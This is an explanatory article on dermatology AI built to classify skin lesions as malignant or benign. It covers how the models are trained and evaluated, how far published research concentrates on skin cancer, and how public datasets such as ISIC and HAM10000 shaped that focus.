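# Dermatology AI built to tell malignant from benign lesions, and how narrowly it has been tested

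## What does a malignant-versus-benign classifier do, and what else do dermatologists see?

Dermatologists treat the skin, hair and nails. They make many of their diagnoses by eye, so dermatology is an obvious field for artificial intelligence (AI) that estimates a diagnosis from a picture. Most published programs of this kind concentrate on telling malignant lesions from benign ones, according to *Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads* (Ward, Li and colleagues, 2024). A lesion is a distinct abnormal spot or growth, as opposed to a widespread rash. Many lesions are neoplasms, or new growths of tissue, which are either malignant (cancer) or benign (harmless).

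The three cancers that matter most here are melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. Melanoma arises from the skin's pigment cells and is the skin cancer most likely to kill. The other two are far more common and arise from keratinocytes, the cells that make up most of the skin's outer layer. The usual benign lookalikes are moles (melanocytic nevi) and seborrheic keratoses, the warty growths that many people get as they age.

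### From a picture of a mole to a verdict

The typical input is a dermoscopic image, taken through a dermatoscope, which is a handheld lens with its own light that reduces reflection from the skin's surface. Pham, Chan and colleagues explain in *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026) that it reveals colors and structures in the upper skin layers that the unaided eye cannot see. The image usually shows one lesion and very little else.

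A computer stores that picture as a grid of numbers, with one set for each pixel. A neural network processes those numbers in a series of layers, multiplying them by adjustable values called weights and combining the results. In *Deep Learning for Dermatologists*, Murphree, Puri and colleagues (2020) play down the usual comparison with the brain and call such a network essentially a statistical model. In their example of a lesion classifier, the early layers detect lines, the middle layers detect ovals, and the deepest layers sort the ovals into categories such as mole or melanoma.

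The weights come from training. Researchers assemble images with a known diagnosis for each, called the reference standard, which for a suspected cancer is normally a biopsy result. The network scores an image, and a formula called the loss function measures how far the score is from the right answer. A common one, binary cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct class, so a melanoma scored at 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 and one scored at 0.1 has a loss of 2.3. A second program then adjusts the weights to lower the loss, and the cycle repeats until performance stops improving. Most teams start with a network already trained on a huge set of everyday photographs, replace its last layer and retrain it on skin images.

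*Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis* (Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues, 2023) describes PROVE-AI, a study that tested a network called ADAE on patients at a New York cancer center. ADAE had won a 2020 melanoma-detection contest. Dermatologists enrolled 603 lesions, all due for biopsy to rule out melanoma, and ADAE turned the dermoscopic image of each one into a single negative number. The closer the number was to zero, the more likely the lesion was to be melanoma.

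A doctor can't use a number like that until someone picks a threshold. The researchers had set theirs in advance, at the level they expected to catch 95% of melanomas, and anything above it counted as suspicious. Biopsies found 95 melanomas, 92 of which had scored above the threshold. Sensitivity, the share of cases with the disease that a test flags, was therefore 96.8%. ADAE cleared 190 of the other 508 lesions and flagged the remaining 318, so its specificity, the share of cases without the disease that a test clears, was 37.4%.

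All the basal and squamous cell carcinomas in the study scored above the threshold, but they counted as false positives because ADAE's target is melanoma. "Malignant versus benign" can mean different things in different studies, so it is worth checking which diagnoses each one counts as positive.

Where the threshold sits is a choice, and it can change the results a great deal. *Melanoma Clinical Decision Support System* reports a single melanoma model at three settings:

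| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Melanomas missed per 100 | False alarms per 100 other lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to favor sensitivity | 96.8% | 75.4% | 3 | 25 |
| Set to balance the two | 91.7% | 91.7% | 8 | 8 |
| Set to favor specificity | 86.6% | 93.4% | 13 | 7 |

The best row depends on how many unnecessary biopsies a doctor would accept to avoid missing one melanoma. Marchetti and colleagues calculate that a doctor who biopsies anything with at least a 5% chance of being melanoma is in effect treating one missed melanoma as being as bad as 19 unnecessary biopsies.

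Sensitivity and specificity change with the threshold, so researchers often also report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which does not depend on it. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random malignant case above a random benign one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. ADAE's AUC was 0.857, so a random melanoma from the study would score higher than a random other lesion about 86% of the time. The dermatologists' estimates, made before they saw ADAE's score, had an AUC of 0.780. The comparison was hard for the dermatologists because every lesion in it had already looked worrying enough to biopsy.

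The dermatologists biopsied every lesion, but they also recorded what they would have decided after seeing ADAE's score. Had they followed those decisions, they would not have biopsied 171 of the 508 non-melanomas and 4 of the 95 melanomas.

All of these figures also depend on where the test images come from. Murphree and colleagues write that researchers usually set aside about a fifth of their images for testing. With 1,000 photographs from one hospital, they would train the network on 800 and test it on the other 200. Testing on those 200 only partly guards against overfitting, in which a network matches its training data closely but does badly on new images, because they share the hospital's cameras, patients and practices with the training set. An external test uses images from a different source. If the network is right on 95% of the held-back images and 80% of images from a second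 hospital, the 80% is the better guide to what a third hospital should expect.

### A yes or no, a short menu, or a ranked list

People use "skin AI" for programs with quite different outputs, and a good score for one kind cannot be read across to another.

ADAE is a binary classifier. It returns one score for one question, and it has no way to express "this is ringworm."

Other models choose among a handful of lesion types. Many of them train on HAM10000, a public collection of about 10,000 dermoscopic images in seven categories. *Skin cancer classification leveraging multi-directional compact convolutional neural network ensembles* lists the collection's contents as 6,705 moles, 1,113 melanomas, 1,099 benign keratoses, 514 basal cell carcinomas, 327 actinic keratoses (scaly, sun-damaged patches that can turn into cancer), 142 blood-vessel lesions and 115 fibromas. A model that answered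 "mole" every time would be right on 67% of those images, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of performance here. None of the seven categories covers eczema, acne or infection.

The broadest models rank hundreds of diseases. *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2025) describes one that takes up to six ordinary photographs, plus answers to 25 questions about symptoms and history, and assigns probabilities to 419 conditions. The usual measure for such a list is top-3 accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the model's three highest-ranked answers. If the correct diagnosis is ringworm and the model lists eczema, psoriasis and ringworm, in that order, the case counts as a success. If that happens in 80 cases out of 100, top-3 accuracy is 80%, even if the model's first choice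 was wrong in most of those 80.

Adding up the probabilities of the malignant conditions on a ranked list gives a cancer score, but the list can't be recovered from that score.

Models that identify a broader range of skin conditions tend to be tested against a different reference standard. A biopsy settles most questions about a suspected melanoma, but doctors rarely biopsy a simple rash, so tests of the broader models rely on a panel of dermatologists who judge photographs. Ward and colleagues, who labeled their images this way, warn that such labels are not equivalent to a clinical diagnosis.

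### What patients bring

There are more than 2,000 skin diseases. An estimated 20 to 25% of people have a chronic inflammatory one, such as eczema or psoriasis, which doctors usually diagnose from its appearance and the patient's history. WHO's *Skin diseases as a global public health priority* (2025) cites 4.69 billion new cases of skin disease worldwide in 2021 and attributes most of the burden in any community to about ten common diagnoses.

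General practitioners handle much of this work. *Skin conditions are the commonest new reason people present to general practitioners* (2011) found that, in practices covering 950,000 people in England and Wales, 24% of those people consulted about a skin problem during 2006. Infections were the largest group of skin problems.

*The spectrum of skin‐related conditions in primary care during 2015–2019* (Salava, Oker‐Blom and Remitz, 2021) is the fullest recent count, covering 1,489,228 skin visits to public-sector general practitioners in Finland. Infections made up 31.5% of the visits, benign neoplasms 15.2%, eczema 15.1%, and skin cancers other than melanoma 1.1%. Melanoma was too rare to have a separate entry in the database. Benign neoplasms and the counted cancers together account for roughly one skin visit in six, and the benign ones outnumber the cancers by more than 13 to 1. These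 figures are rough despite the large sample, because no dermatologist checked the diagnoses, the database keeps only one main diagnosis per visit, and 14% of the visits are in an unsorted "other" group that probably includes contact dermatitis and rosacea.

The mix of conditions is different again among people who have not yet seen a doctor. Ward and colleagues placed advertisements next to skin-related Google searches in the United States and invited those who clicked to upload photographs. Of the 2,835 contributions that dermatologists could label, about 5% showed a neoplasm. Across the collection, 89% were allergic, infectious or inflammatory conditions, and more than half of the problems had begun within the previous week. The advertisements also ran next to searches about moles, so the choice of search terms doesn't fully explain the low share of neoplasms. The method misses some chronic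 disease, because people who already have a diagnosis tend to search for treatment and outlook instead.

In an electronic consultation, a clinic sends photographs and notes to a dermatologist, who replies. In the Stanford consultations that Rikhye and colleagues used, neoplasms were 97 of the 539 cases photographed by patients, or 18.0%. To make room for rarer conditions, the researchers had kept only 20% of the eczema cases and half of the unspecified rashes and seborrheic keratoses. Eczema cases were cut the most, so the true share of neoplasms was probably lower than 18%. For cases photographed by clinicians, the published table lists the share as 28.6%, but its counts, 334 of 1,476, work out to 22.6%.

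Dermatologists' caseloads contain even more growths. *Store-and-forward teledermatology in a Spanish health area significantly increases access to dermatology* lists the specialist's diagnosis for 1,000 patients referred by family doctors. Seborrheic keratosis was the most common named diagnosis at 12.2%, followed by moles at 7.7% and non-melanoma skin cancer at 7.4%.

| Source | Cases | Growths of any kind | Skin cancers |
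|---|---|---|---|
| Ward and colleagues, US internet users | 2,835 | 5.2% | 0.9% |
| Salava and colleagues, Finnish general practice | 1,489,228 | 16.3% | 1.1%, without melanoma |
| Rikhye and colleagues, US e-consultations with patients' photographs | 539 | 18.0% | not separated |
| *Store-and-forward teledermatology in a Spanish health area significantly increases access to dermatology*, referrals | 1,000 | at least 29.1% | at least 7.4% |

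The rows come from different countries and sort diseases differently, so the exact gaps between them mean little. But the larger share of tumors in specialist clinics is believable because it also appears within Scotland. Benign tumors there were 11.4% of skin consultations in general practice and 23.8% in hospital clinics, where malignant tumors made up another 16.4%. Family doctors plausibly treat many rashes and infections themselves and refer the growths they are unsure about. The question of whether a lesion is cancer therefore comes up much more often in a specialist's clinic than in a family doctor's office or on a patient's phone.

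Even among specialists, the mix of conditions varies by place. *Pattern of Skin Diseases at a Dermatology Center* describes a dermatology outpatient clinic where dermatitis and eczema made up 20.9% of the 5,969 visits in a year, and acne 17.6%. On the Indonesian island of Sumba, local health workers sent cases to dermatologists remotely. *Teledermatology to Improve Access to and Quality of Skin Care* reports that infections and infestations accounted for 52.8% of these consultations and eczema for 27.7%.

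## How much of published dermatology AI is about skin cancer?

In the clearest count available, 56 of 70 dermatology AI studies (80%) included at least one malignant neoplasm (skin cancer) in the task. Daneshjou, Smith and colleagues (2021) reported the count in *Lack of Transparency and Potential Bias in Artificial Intelligence Data Sets*. They searched PubMed, an index of medical research, for peer-reviewed papers in English published between January 2015 and November 2020, and kept studies that built or tested a deep learning model (a neural network with many layers) to diagnose, triage or monitor skin disease from dermoscopic images or clinical photographs.

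In *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Dermatology*, Gomolin, Netchiporouk and colleagues (2020) wrote that most applications focus on telling benign lesions from malignant ones, but they were describing the literature and gave no count. The 80% figure measures something wider, although it is often taken as proof of their statement.

### What the 80% includes

A study counts among the 56 if its model's possible answers include at least one cancer. A detector that only looks for melanoma would qualify, and so would a model for 400 diseases if one of them is a cancer. At least one of the 56 studies used a broad model. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2020) built a system that produces a differential diagnosis, a list of the diseases that could explain a patient's skin problem. Daneshjou and colleagues cite it as an example of a study that labeled skin cancers by panel opinion instead of biopsy,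 so cancers were part of its task, but it is not a malignant-versus-benign classifier.

Daneshjou and colleagues don't report how many of the 56 return a plain yes or no, but their other figures suggest that models limited to lesions were common. Of the 70 studies, 28 (40%) used images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), whose best-known collections contain lesions and no rashes. Among studies that trained a new model, the median number of images was 10,015, exactly the size of HAM10000, the seven-category collection. Some of the 28 may have added images from elsewhere, so 40% isn't a firm minimum for the share of lesion-only models.

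A lesion-only model can have more than two categories, and reviews describe the seven in HAM10000 inconsistently. *Advancements and challenges of artificial intelligence in dermatology* (Yu, Cheong and colleagues, 2025) calls them seven common skin diseases. *Exploring the Challenge and Value of Deep Learning in Automated Skin Disease* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists all seven as types of skin cancer, including ordinary moles. Only melanoma and basal cell carcinoma are plainly cancers. Counts based on titles and abstracts will therefore misclassify some papers, because a paper about "multi-disease" classification may cover only lesions and one about "skin cancer" classification may use mostly pictures of moles.

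### Melanoma against everything else

Yu and colleagues searched two English-language and two Chinese databases for journal articles on dermatology AI with a connection to China, published from January 2013 to April 2025. Of the 227 articles they found, 81 dealt with a single disease, and 46 of those 81 (57%) were about melanoma. Acne was second with 9 studies, followed by psoriasis with 5, vitiligo and mpox with 3 each, and actinic keratosis and atopic dermatitis, the most common form of eczema, with 2 each.

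Some of the 46 melanoma studies may not have diagnosed lesions at all. Of all 227 studies, 66 dealt only with segmentation, in which the model traces the outline of a lesion but does not diagnose it.

The other 146 studies each covered several diseases, but only 11 covered more than eight, and the broadest covered 14. Dermatology includes more than 2,000 diseases. At least 13 of the 146 studies were lesion models of the HAM10000 kind, because Yu and colleagues selected 13 of those to compare. The true number is probably much higher.

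The search terms may have inflated these figures. A paper had to mention "dermatology" or "skin lesion", together with "image diagnosis", "clinical application" or "segmentation", and researchers who work on moles and melanomas are especially likely to write about segmenting skin lesions. The 57% also can't be generalized to the whole world because of the restriction to China.

It could also be that dermatologists write a great deal about melanoma in general, and that AI researchers have simply followed them. *Global Burden of Skin Disease Representation in the Literature* gives a baseline, with counts for 19,727 papers in dermatology journals from 2015 to 2020:

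| Disease | Single-disease AI studies in Yu and colleagues | Papers in dermatology journals, 2015–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 46 | 1,995 |
| Acne | 9 | 477 |
| Psoriasis | 5 | 1,936 |
| Dermatitis (atopic dermatitis only, in the AI column) | 2 | 1,927 |

In the journals as a whole, melanoma, psoriasis and dermatitis get nearly equal attention, but in the AI studies melanoma leads psoriasis by about nine to one and atopic dermatitis by 23 to one. Melanoma leads acne by roughly four to one in the journals and five to one in the AI studies, so AI researchers seem to have kept an existing gap and widened it only slightly. These ratios are imprecise because they rest on a handful of AI studies from one country, and "dermatitis" is a broader term than "atopic dermatitis". Still, mismatched samples alone are unlikely to explain differences as large as those for psoriasis and atopic dermatitis.

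Disease burden does not explain the ranking either. The same article places dermatitis first, acne second and melanoma eighth among skin conditions by disability-adjusted life years, which add the years lost to early death to the years lived with disability.

A newer count gives a similar share for melanoma. *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (Ivanovic, Popa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 30 studies published between January 2000 and March 2025, drawn from a search of three databases. Melanoma was the main focus of 18 (60%). Two studies concerned onychomycosis (a fungal nail infection), and there was one each on acne, vitiligo and lupus.

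That 60% deserves less weight than its date might suggest. Not all of the 30 studies are about diagnosis from pictures of the skin. Some use microscope slides of lymph nodes, and two are surveys of attitudes to AI. Publishers have retracted two others. The selection also looks incomplete, because it includes nothing from 2010 to 2017, even though Ivanovic and colleagues describe a 2017 paper by Esteva and colleagues on skin cancer classification as a landmark.

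### Counts that come out lower

One review seems to contradict this. Ragi, Desai and colleagues (*Cutis*, 2025) searched PubMed in September 2022 and kept 58 studies that used machine learning on images of skin, hair or nails for diagnosis or screening. Only 13 (22%) were about pigmented lesions. Another 15 covered mixed conditions, 11 wounds and 10 inflammatory diseases, with 3 each for acne, psoriasis and onychomycosis. If acne and psoriasis are counted as inflammatory diseases, that group has 16 studies, more than pigmented lesions.

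Part of the gap with Daneshjou and colleagues comes from how the two reviews categorize studies. Daneshjou and colleagues would include a model that recognizes eczema, psoriasis and basal cell carcinoma in their 80%, while the other review would class it as "mixed". But even if all 15 mixed studies included a cancer, the total would be 28 of 58, or 48%, still far short of 80%.

The rest of the gap probably reflects which studies Ragi and colleagues were looking for. They say they investigated who builds AI for conditions other than skin cancer. Their stated inclusion rules do not exclude cancer, and they included 13 studies of pigmented lesions. But a set of studies collected to examine other conditions is a poor guide to how common cancer studies are.

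Pérez‐Lalinde and Flores, in *Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, also report a lower figure. Of the 56 items they included from a search covering January 2015 to September 2025, they classed 39% as skin cancer detection and 11% as predictive models of inflammatory disease. However, about two thirds of the 56 are reviews. Several reviews can cover the same original study, and a general review of dermatology AI may not fit under any single disease, so the 39% reflects reviewers' choice of topics more than the share of research devoted to skin cancer.

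Some reviews deliberately exclude cancer, so they cannot show what share of dermatology AI research is about it. Silva, Rubinho and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence on inflammatory dermatoses*, selected 19 articles from 2013 to 2023 on inflammatory disease. *Emerging Uses of Artificial Intelligence in Chronic Dermatologic Disease* covers 12 common chronic conditions and excludes malignant and premalignant ones. Dividing the number of articles in such a review by the number of records its search returned would not give the non-cancer share, because the discarded records are mostly duplicates, commentaries and papers on unrelated subjects. Ragi and colleagues discarded 958 of 1,016 records and Yu and colleagues 1,167 of 1,394, and neither set of discarded records was made up of cancer studies.

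The choice of database may matter as much as the inclusion rules. Daneshjou and colleagues and Ragi and colleagues both searched only PubMed. When Liu and colleagues searched four databases for deep learning studies of skin disease, only 22 of roughly 810 records came from PubMed. A low count was to be expected, because their search required technical phrases such as "class imbalance", which favors engineering papers. But Daneshjou and colleagues also warn that many AI preprints and conference papers never reach PubMed, and Gomolin and colleagues observe that engineers write most of the original studies. If engineers favor lesion images even more than medical researchers do, 80% is too low, but the counts give no direct evidence of whether they do.

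Other researchers have looked at datasets instead of studies. *Evaluation of diagnosis diversity in artificial intelligence datasets* (Chen, Rotemberg and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the range of diagnoses that datasets contain. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2026) pooled 29 public datasets with 1.1 million images and found them heavily weighted towards benign neoplasms and melanoma. That fits with the study counts but cannot confirm the 80%, because a few very large archives can dominate a count of images.

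### Is the share falling?

Side by side, the five counts look like this:

| Source | Search period | What they included | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daneshjou and colleagues | Jan 2015 – Nov 2020 | Deep learning on skin images, PubMed, English only | Any skin cancer in the task | 56 of 70 (80%) |
| Ragi and colleagues | Up to Sept 2022 | Machine learning on images of skin, hair or nails, PubMed | Pigmented lesions as the category | 13 of 58 (22%) |
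| Yu and colleagues | Jan 2013 – Apr 2025 | Dermatology AI related to China, no conference papers | Melanoma, among single-disease studies | 46 of 81 (57%) |
| Ivanovic and colleagues | Jan 2000 – Mar 2025 | Any AI in dermatology with quantitative results | Melanoma as the main focus | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Pérez‐Lalinde and Flores | Jan 2015 – Sept 2025 | Original studies and reviews | Skin cancer detection | 39% of 56 |

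At most, the five counts support the conclusion that most published AI for diagnosing skin disease from images has at least one skin cancer among its targets, and that researchers study melanoma on its own far more often than any other disease. Models that cover more than a handful of diseases are a small minority in the Chinese literature and may be elsewhere. It is plausible that most models give a binary malignant-or-benign answer, but none of the five counts measures this.

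The 80%, 60% and 39% figures don't show a decline, because they cover heavily overlapping periods and measure different things. The 80% is the share of papers whose task included any skin cancer, the 60% is the share that focused mainly on melanoma, and the 39% is the share about detecting any skin cancer, in a set made up mostly of reviews. A model that recognizes 30 diseases, two of them cancers, would count towards the 80% but not the 60%. Showing a decline would require applying one rule to each year's papers separately, and none of these reviews does that.

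The subject appears to be broadening, at least in dermatology journals. Wang, Meng and Zhang (2023), in *Past, present, and future of global research on artificial intelligence applications*, analyzed 406 papers published up to the end of 2022 and grouped their keywords by topic and average year. The early work centered on computer-assisted diagnosis of melanoma. The keywords with the most recent average dates included onychomycosis, diabetic foot ulcer and chronic wound, and "skin disease" was among the terms whose use rose sharply from 2020. But a keyword's average date doesn't reflect how many papers use it, so a topic with five recent papers will look newer than one with 200 papers spread over 20 years. The analysis also included only journals that the Web of Science database classes as dermatology, which leaves out most engineering journals.

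The number of skin cancer studies could be growing quickly even as their share of dermatology AI research falls. Liu and colleagues counted 7 studies from 2020, 18 from 2022, 22 from 2024 and 15 from the first half of 2025, and they describe the set as mainly about skin lesions, especially cancer. That focus is partly a result of their search, which included the term "skin cancer", but the counts do show that interest continued.

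Skin cancer detection is also the main subject of the field's 15 most-cited studies, according to *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (2026). Citations take years to build up, so a list like that would be slow to reflect a change of direction. The counts of studies also miss anything published in 2026, because the most recent search among them ended in September 2025.

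## Why did researchers settle on this task?

Researchers started with skin cancer because it can kill and because a biopsy gives a reliable diagnosis to train on. Free public image collections came later and were probably the main reason researchers kept working on the task. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018), in *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*, cite a 1994 study in which Binder and colleagues had already trained a neural network on dermoscopic images to tell melanomas from moles.

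### The case for starting with cancer

Melanoma makes up about 4% of skin cancers but causes about 75% of skin cancer deaths (Haggenmüller, Maron and colleagues, *Skin cancer classification via convolutional neural networks*, 2021). Górecki, Tatka and Brusey, in *Artificial Intelligence and New Technologies in Melanoma Diagnosis* (2025), cite 331,722 new cases and 58,667 deaths worldwide in 2022. They give a five-year survival rate above 99% for melanoma that has not spread and 30% for melanoma that has spread to distant parts of the body. Part of that gap exists because slow-growing melanomas are both easier to catch early and less likely to kill, so earlier detection would not close all of it. But surgeons can cure many early melanomas by cutting them out, so missing one can lead to a death that a short operation would have prevented.

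Doctors also need help telling malignant lesions from benign ones. Even specialists with a dermatoscope rarely catch more than 80% of melanomas, according to Haggenmüller and colleagues. Górecki and colleagues write that doctors in many health systems perform more than nine biopsies for each melanoma they find. A better test could reduce both missed melanomas and unnecessary biopsies.

Dermatologists are also scarce. *Deep skin diseases diagnostic system with Dual-channel Image and Extracted Text* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that China has 2.1 dermatologists per 100,000 people, about half the recommended number. It also cites earlier research in which non-specialists got between 24% and 70% of skin diagnoses right. A program that helped family doctors decide which patients to send to a dermatologist first would be useful even if it recognized only cancer.

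These are strong reasons to build melanoma detectors, but they don't explain why researchers built so little else. The shortage of dermatologists also affects people with rashes, and Li and colleagues use it to justify a model for 31 common skin diseases, trained on a collection with no cancers. Danger to patients doesn't explain the pattern in China either, where melanoma is relatively rare but dominated the single-disease studies that Yu and colleagues found.

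### Biopsies and contests with dermatologists

A biopsy settles the diagnosis for most suspected skin cancers. Eczema has no equivalent test, so a network trained on eczema photographs is mostly trained to match dermatologists' opinions.

In the best-known study in the field, *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (2017), Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues collected 129,450 images of 2,032 diseases and grouped the diseases into 757 classes for training. They first had the network sort images into benign lesions, malignant lesions and conditions that are not growths. Its accuracy averaged 72.1% across the three groups, while two dermatologists who tried some of the same images scored about 66%. With nine narrower groups, the network's accuracy fell to 55.4%, and the dermatologists scored 53.3% and 55.0%.

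Esteva and colleagues called these results "inconclusive" because dermatologists had labeled the images, often without a biopsy. For the test they considered conclusive, they used only biopsy-proven images and had the network make two narrow distinctions, keratinocyte carcinoma from seborrheic keratosis and melanoma from moles. They tested the second on both ordinary photographs and dermoscopic images, which made three image sets in all. For each set, at least 21 dermatologists said whether they would biopsy or treat each lesion or reassure the patient. The network's AUC was above 0.91 on every set, and the network did better than most of the dermatologists. None of the sets contained a rash, so the famous result covers very little of what the network had trained on.

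A yes-or-no question makes it easy to compare dermatologists with a neural network. Each dermatologist's answers produce one sensitivity and one specificity, which make a single point on a graph. The network produces a probability, so moving the threshold for calling a lesion malignant traces out a curve, and any dermatologist whose point falls below the curve did worse than the network. To run the same comparison with rashes, researchers would first have to agree on the right answers, then decide how to score a dermatologist who wrote "eczema, possibly psoriasis" when the answer was psoriasis.

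*Man against machine* (Haenssle et al., 2018) reported a larger comparison of a neural network with 58 dermatologists, using 100 dermoscopic images. From the images alone, the dermatologists averaged 86.6% sensitivity and 71.3% specificity. At the same sensitivity, the network's specificity was 82.5%, or about 17 false alarms per 100 benign lesions instead of 29. Close-up photographs and clinical information raised the dermatologists' sensitivity to 88.9% and their specificity to 75.7%, still below the network's 82.5%.

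Both networks are long out of date, but later researchers adopted the format. Haggenmüller and colleagues found 19 further studies, published up to early 2021, that compared AI with clinicians at classifying skin cancers including melanoma. In all 19, the AI did at least as well as the clinicians. Eleven of the studies used dermoscopic images, and 8 of those 11 used a binary classification task. One comparison, *Deep neural networks are superior to dermatologists* (2019), used only biopsy-proven images and allowed only two diagnoses. Half of its 4,204 training images were melanomas and half were moles, and the images the dermatologists judged were split the same way.

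Biopsies only partly explain why researchers chose skin cancer. Daneshjou and colleagues counted 56 studies with a skin cancer in the task, and 20 of them did not report a biopsy result for every cancer. The researchers in those 20 studies accepted weaker labels for some cancers. Haggenmüller and colleagues also cite disagreement of up to 25% between individual pathologists on whether a lesion is a melanoma. Still, a biopsy gives a much more definite answer than anything available for eczema, and Esteva and colleagues say they narrowed their test because they needed one.

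### Pictures taken under similar conditions

Phone photographs of the same mole can differ in zoom, angle and lighting, and a program has to learn to ignore those differences. Dermoscopy removes much of this variation because it largely fixes the distance and the light.

Before 2016, most researchers wrote programs that worked in stages, first cleaning up the picture, then tracing the lesion's outline, measuring chosen features and classifying the lesion from those measurements. A bad outline often caused errors in the later stages, as Brinker, Hekler and colleagues point out in *Skin Cancer Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks*. These older methods could classify a lesion as benign or malignant but did poorly at sorting clinical photographs into many diseases, according to *The Possibility of Deep Learning-Based, Computer-Aided Skin Tumor Classifiers*. In 2016, all 25 teams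 in a melanoma contest used convolutional neural networks, which learn the useful features from the images.

The need for standardized pictures became a weaker reason to avoid other diseases after Esteva and colleagues' network did well on photographs of lesions. Only 3,374 of their images were dermoscopic. Li and colleagues see an advantage in photographs taken in natural light, because these resemble the everyday pictures that most networks are first trained on.

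*What is AI?*, a 2020 review, describes networks for inflammatory skin diseases as generally less successful than those for lesions. That may be because these diseases are harder to classify, or because fewer people had collected labeled pictures of them.

### A free archive with its own contest

ISIC set up its public archive to reduce skin cancer deaths and promote digital skin imaging, according to *Skin Cancer Classification With Deep Learning*. Concern about cancer therefore determined what went into the archive. By March 2016 it held 12,086 dermoscopic images, each labeled benign or malignant (*Comparison of computer systems and ranking criteria for automatic melanoma detection*, 2018), so anyone who downloaded them had a binary task ready to use.

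ISIC also began a public contest that year. According to Gutman, Codella and colleagues (2016) in *Skin Lesion Analysis toward Melanoma Detection*, teams received 900 labeled images for training and then ran their programs on 379 more. They could trace lesions, find particular structures in them, and enter a classification task by returning a probability of malignancy for each image. The contest drew 38 participants and 79 submissions. In *Skin Lesion Analysis Toward Melanoma Detection 2018*, Codella, Rotemberg and colleagues (2019) report more than 900 registrations for the first two contests and write that other groups had tacitly accepted them as a "de-facto reference standard."

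By February 2018, more than 93% of the archive's images showed either a mole or a melanoma. Tschandl and colleagues say that the limits of the available datasets were the reason past research had concentrated on telling those two apart, at the expense of other pigmented lesions that are common in practice. They assembled HAM10000 to correct this, and ISIC used it as the training set for its 2018 classification contest. Their figures show how much it changed:

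| Class | ISIC archive, February 2018 | HAM10000 | Share of HAM10000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moles | 11,861 | 6,705 | 66.9% |
| Melanoma | 1,019 | 1,113 | 11.1% |
| Benign keratoses | 575 | 1,099 | 11.0% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 33 | 514 | 5.1% |
| Actinic keratoses and Bowen's disease (an early, non-invasive carcinoma) | 2 | 327 | 3.3% |
| Blood-vessel lesions | 15 | 142 | 1.4% |
| Dermatofibromas (benign fibrous growths) | 7 | 115 | 1.1% |
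| **All images** | **13,786** | **10,015** | |

The archive's total includes some images outside the seven classes.

HAM10000 was a real improvement, particularly for basal cell carcinoma. The 2018 contest also changed its main measure to balanced accuracy, which is the share of each class that a program labels correctly, averaged across classes. A program that labels every image a mole scores 14% on that measure, and the best entry scored 88.5%.

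But all seven classes are types of pigmented lesion. That leaves out rashes, acne, infections and invasive squamous cell carcinoma, which usually has no pigment. Tschandl and colleagues also left out completely non-pigmented versions of the lesions they included, and anything under a nail, in the eye or on a mucous membrane. They dropped cases in which the pathologist was unsure and images that were out of focus.

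The images in HAM10000 came from a Vienna referral center that specializes in finding melanoma early in high-risk patients, and from a skin cancer practice in Queensland, Australia. Its seven classes covered more than 95% of the pigmented lesions examined at those two clinics. The dataset is therefore a reasonable sample of the lesions it was meant to represent, but not of skin disease in general.

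Its labels also don't all come from biopsies. Pathologists had confirmed the diagnosis for 53.3% of the images. Most of the others were labeled benign because they showed a mole that had not changed during follow-up, or because two experts had independently judged the lesion benign. In one group of 3,954 images from Vienna, nearly all showing moles, only 1.2% had a pathologist's diagnosis.

Daneshjou and colleagues reviewed 70 studies, 28 of which used ISIC. The next most used public collection, MED-NODE, appeared in 5. Its 170 clinical photographs also show only melanomas and moles.

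Public photographs of other diseases existed, but the main shortage was of images with labels that a researcher could defend. At least three of the 70 studies drew on DermNet NZ, a website with more than 20,000 pictures in thousands of categories, yet Daneshjou and colleagues could find no statement of how its diagnoses were established.

Free data also helps explain the Chinese figures. Of the 144 studies that Yu and colleagues describe as trained on public datasets, 58 used ISIC's 2018 set, 57 its 2017 set and 35 its 2016 set, and some used more than one dataset. PH2, a Portuguese collection of 160 moles and 40 melanomas, was used in 33. A computer scientist in Shanghai could download thousands of labeled lesion images without contacting a hospital, but would have needed partners, permissions and perhaps years to collect as many cases of eczema.

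### Why new papers keep using the old images

Suppose a team wants to show that its new kind of network is better than earlier ones. If it tests the network on HAM10000, it can compare the score with dozens of published ones. A new collection of eczema photographs would have no published scores, so the team couldn't tell whether a score of 85% meant a good network or easy pictures. The team therefore chooses HAM10000 and publishes its score, which gives the next team one more result to beat.

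Reviewers and critics also push researchers toward public benchmarks. In 2018, Brinker and colleagues complained that private datasets made methods hard to compare and urged future researchers to use public benchmarks. A year later, *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network* criticized Esteva and colleagues for neither releasing their data nor testing on a public benchmark, which made their results impossible to reproduce or validate.

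The criticism was fair, but following the advice meant using lesion images, because those were the images in the popular benchmarks. Other researchers could not use Esteva and colleagues' much broader collection as a benchmark while it stayed private. Daneshjou and colleagues estimate that about three quarters of the images in the 70 studies they reviewed were private, and most private datasets were used in only one study.

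The habit has lasted into 2026. *Improved CNN with BiLSTM model for early melanoma and skin lesion classification* cites wide use of HAM10000 as a standard dataset as one reason for choosing it. Models with broader aims rely on the same images. The tests of PanDerm, a general dermatology model described in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, include HAM10000. *M-IDoL* (2026) presents a model for many kinds of medical image, and the dermatology data it describes comes from the ISIC contests.

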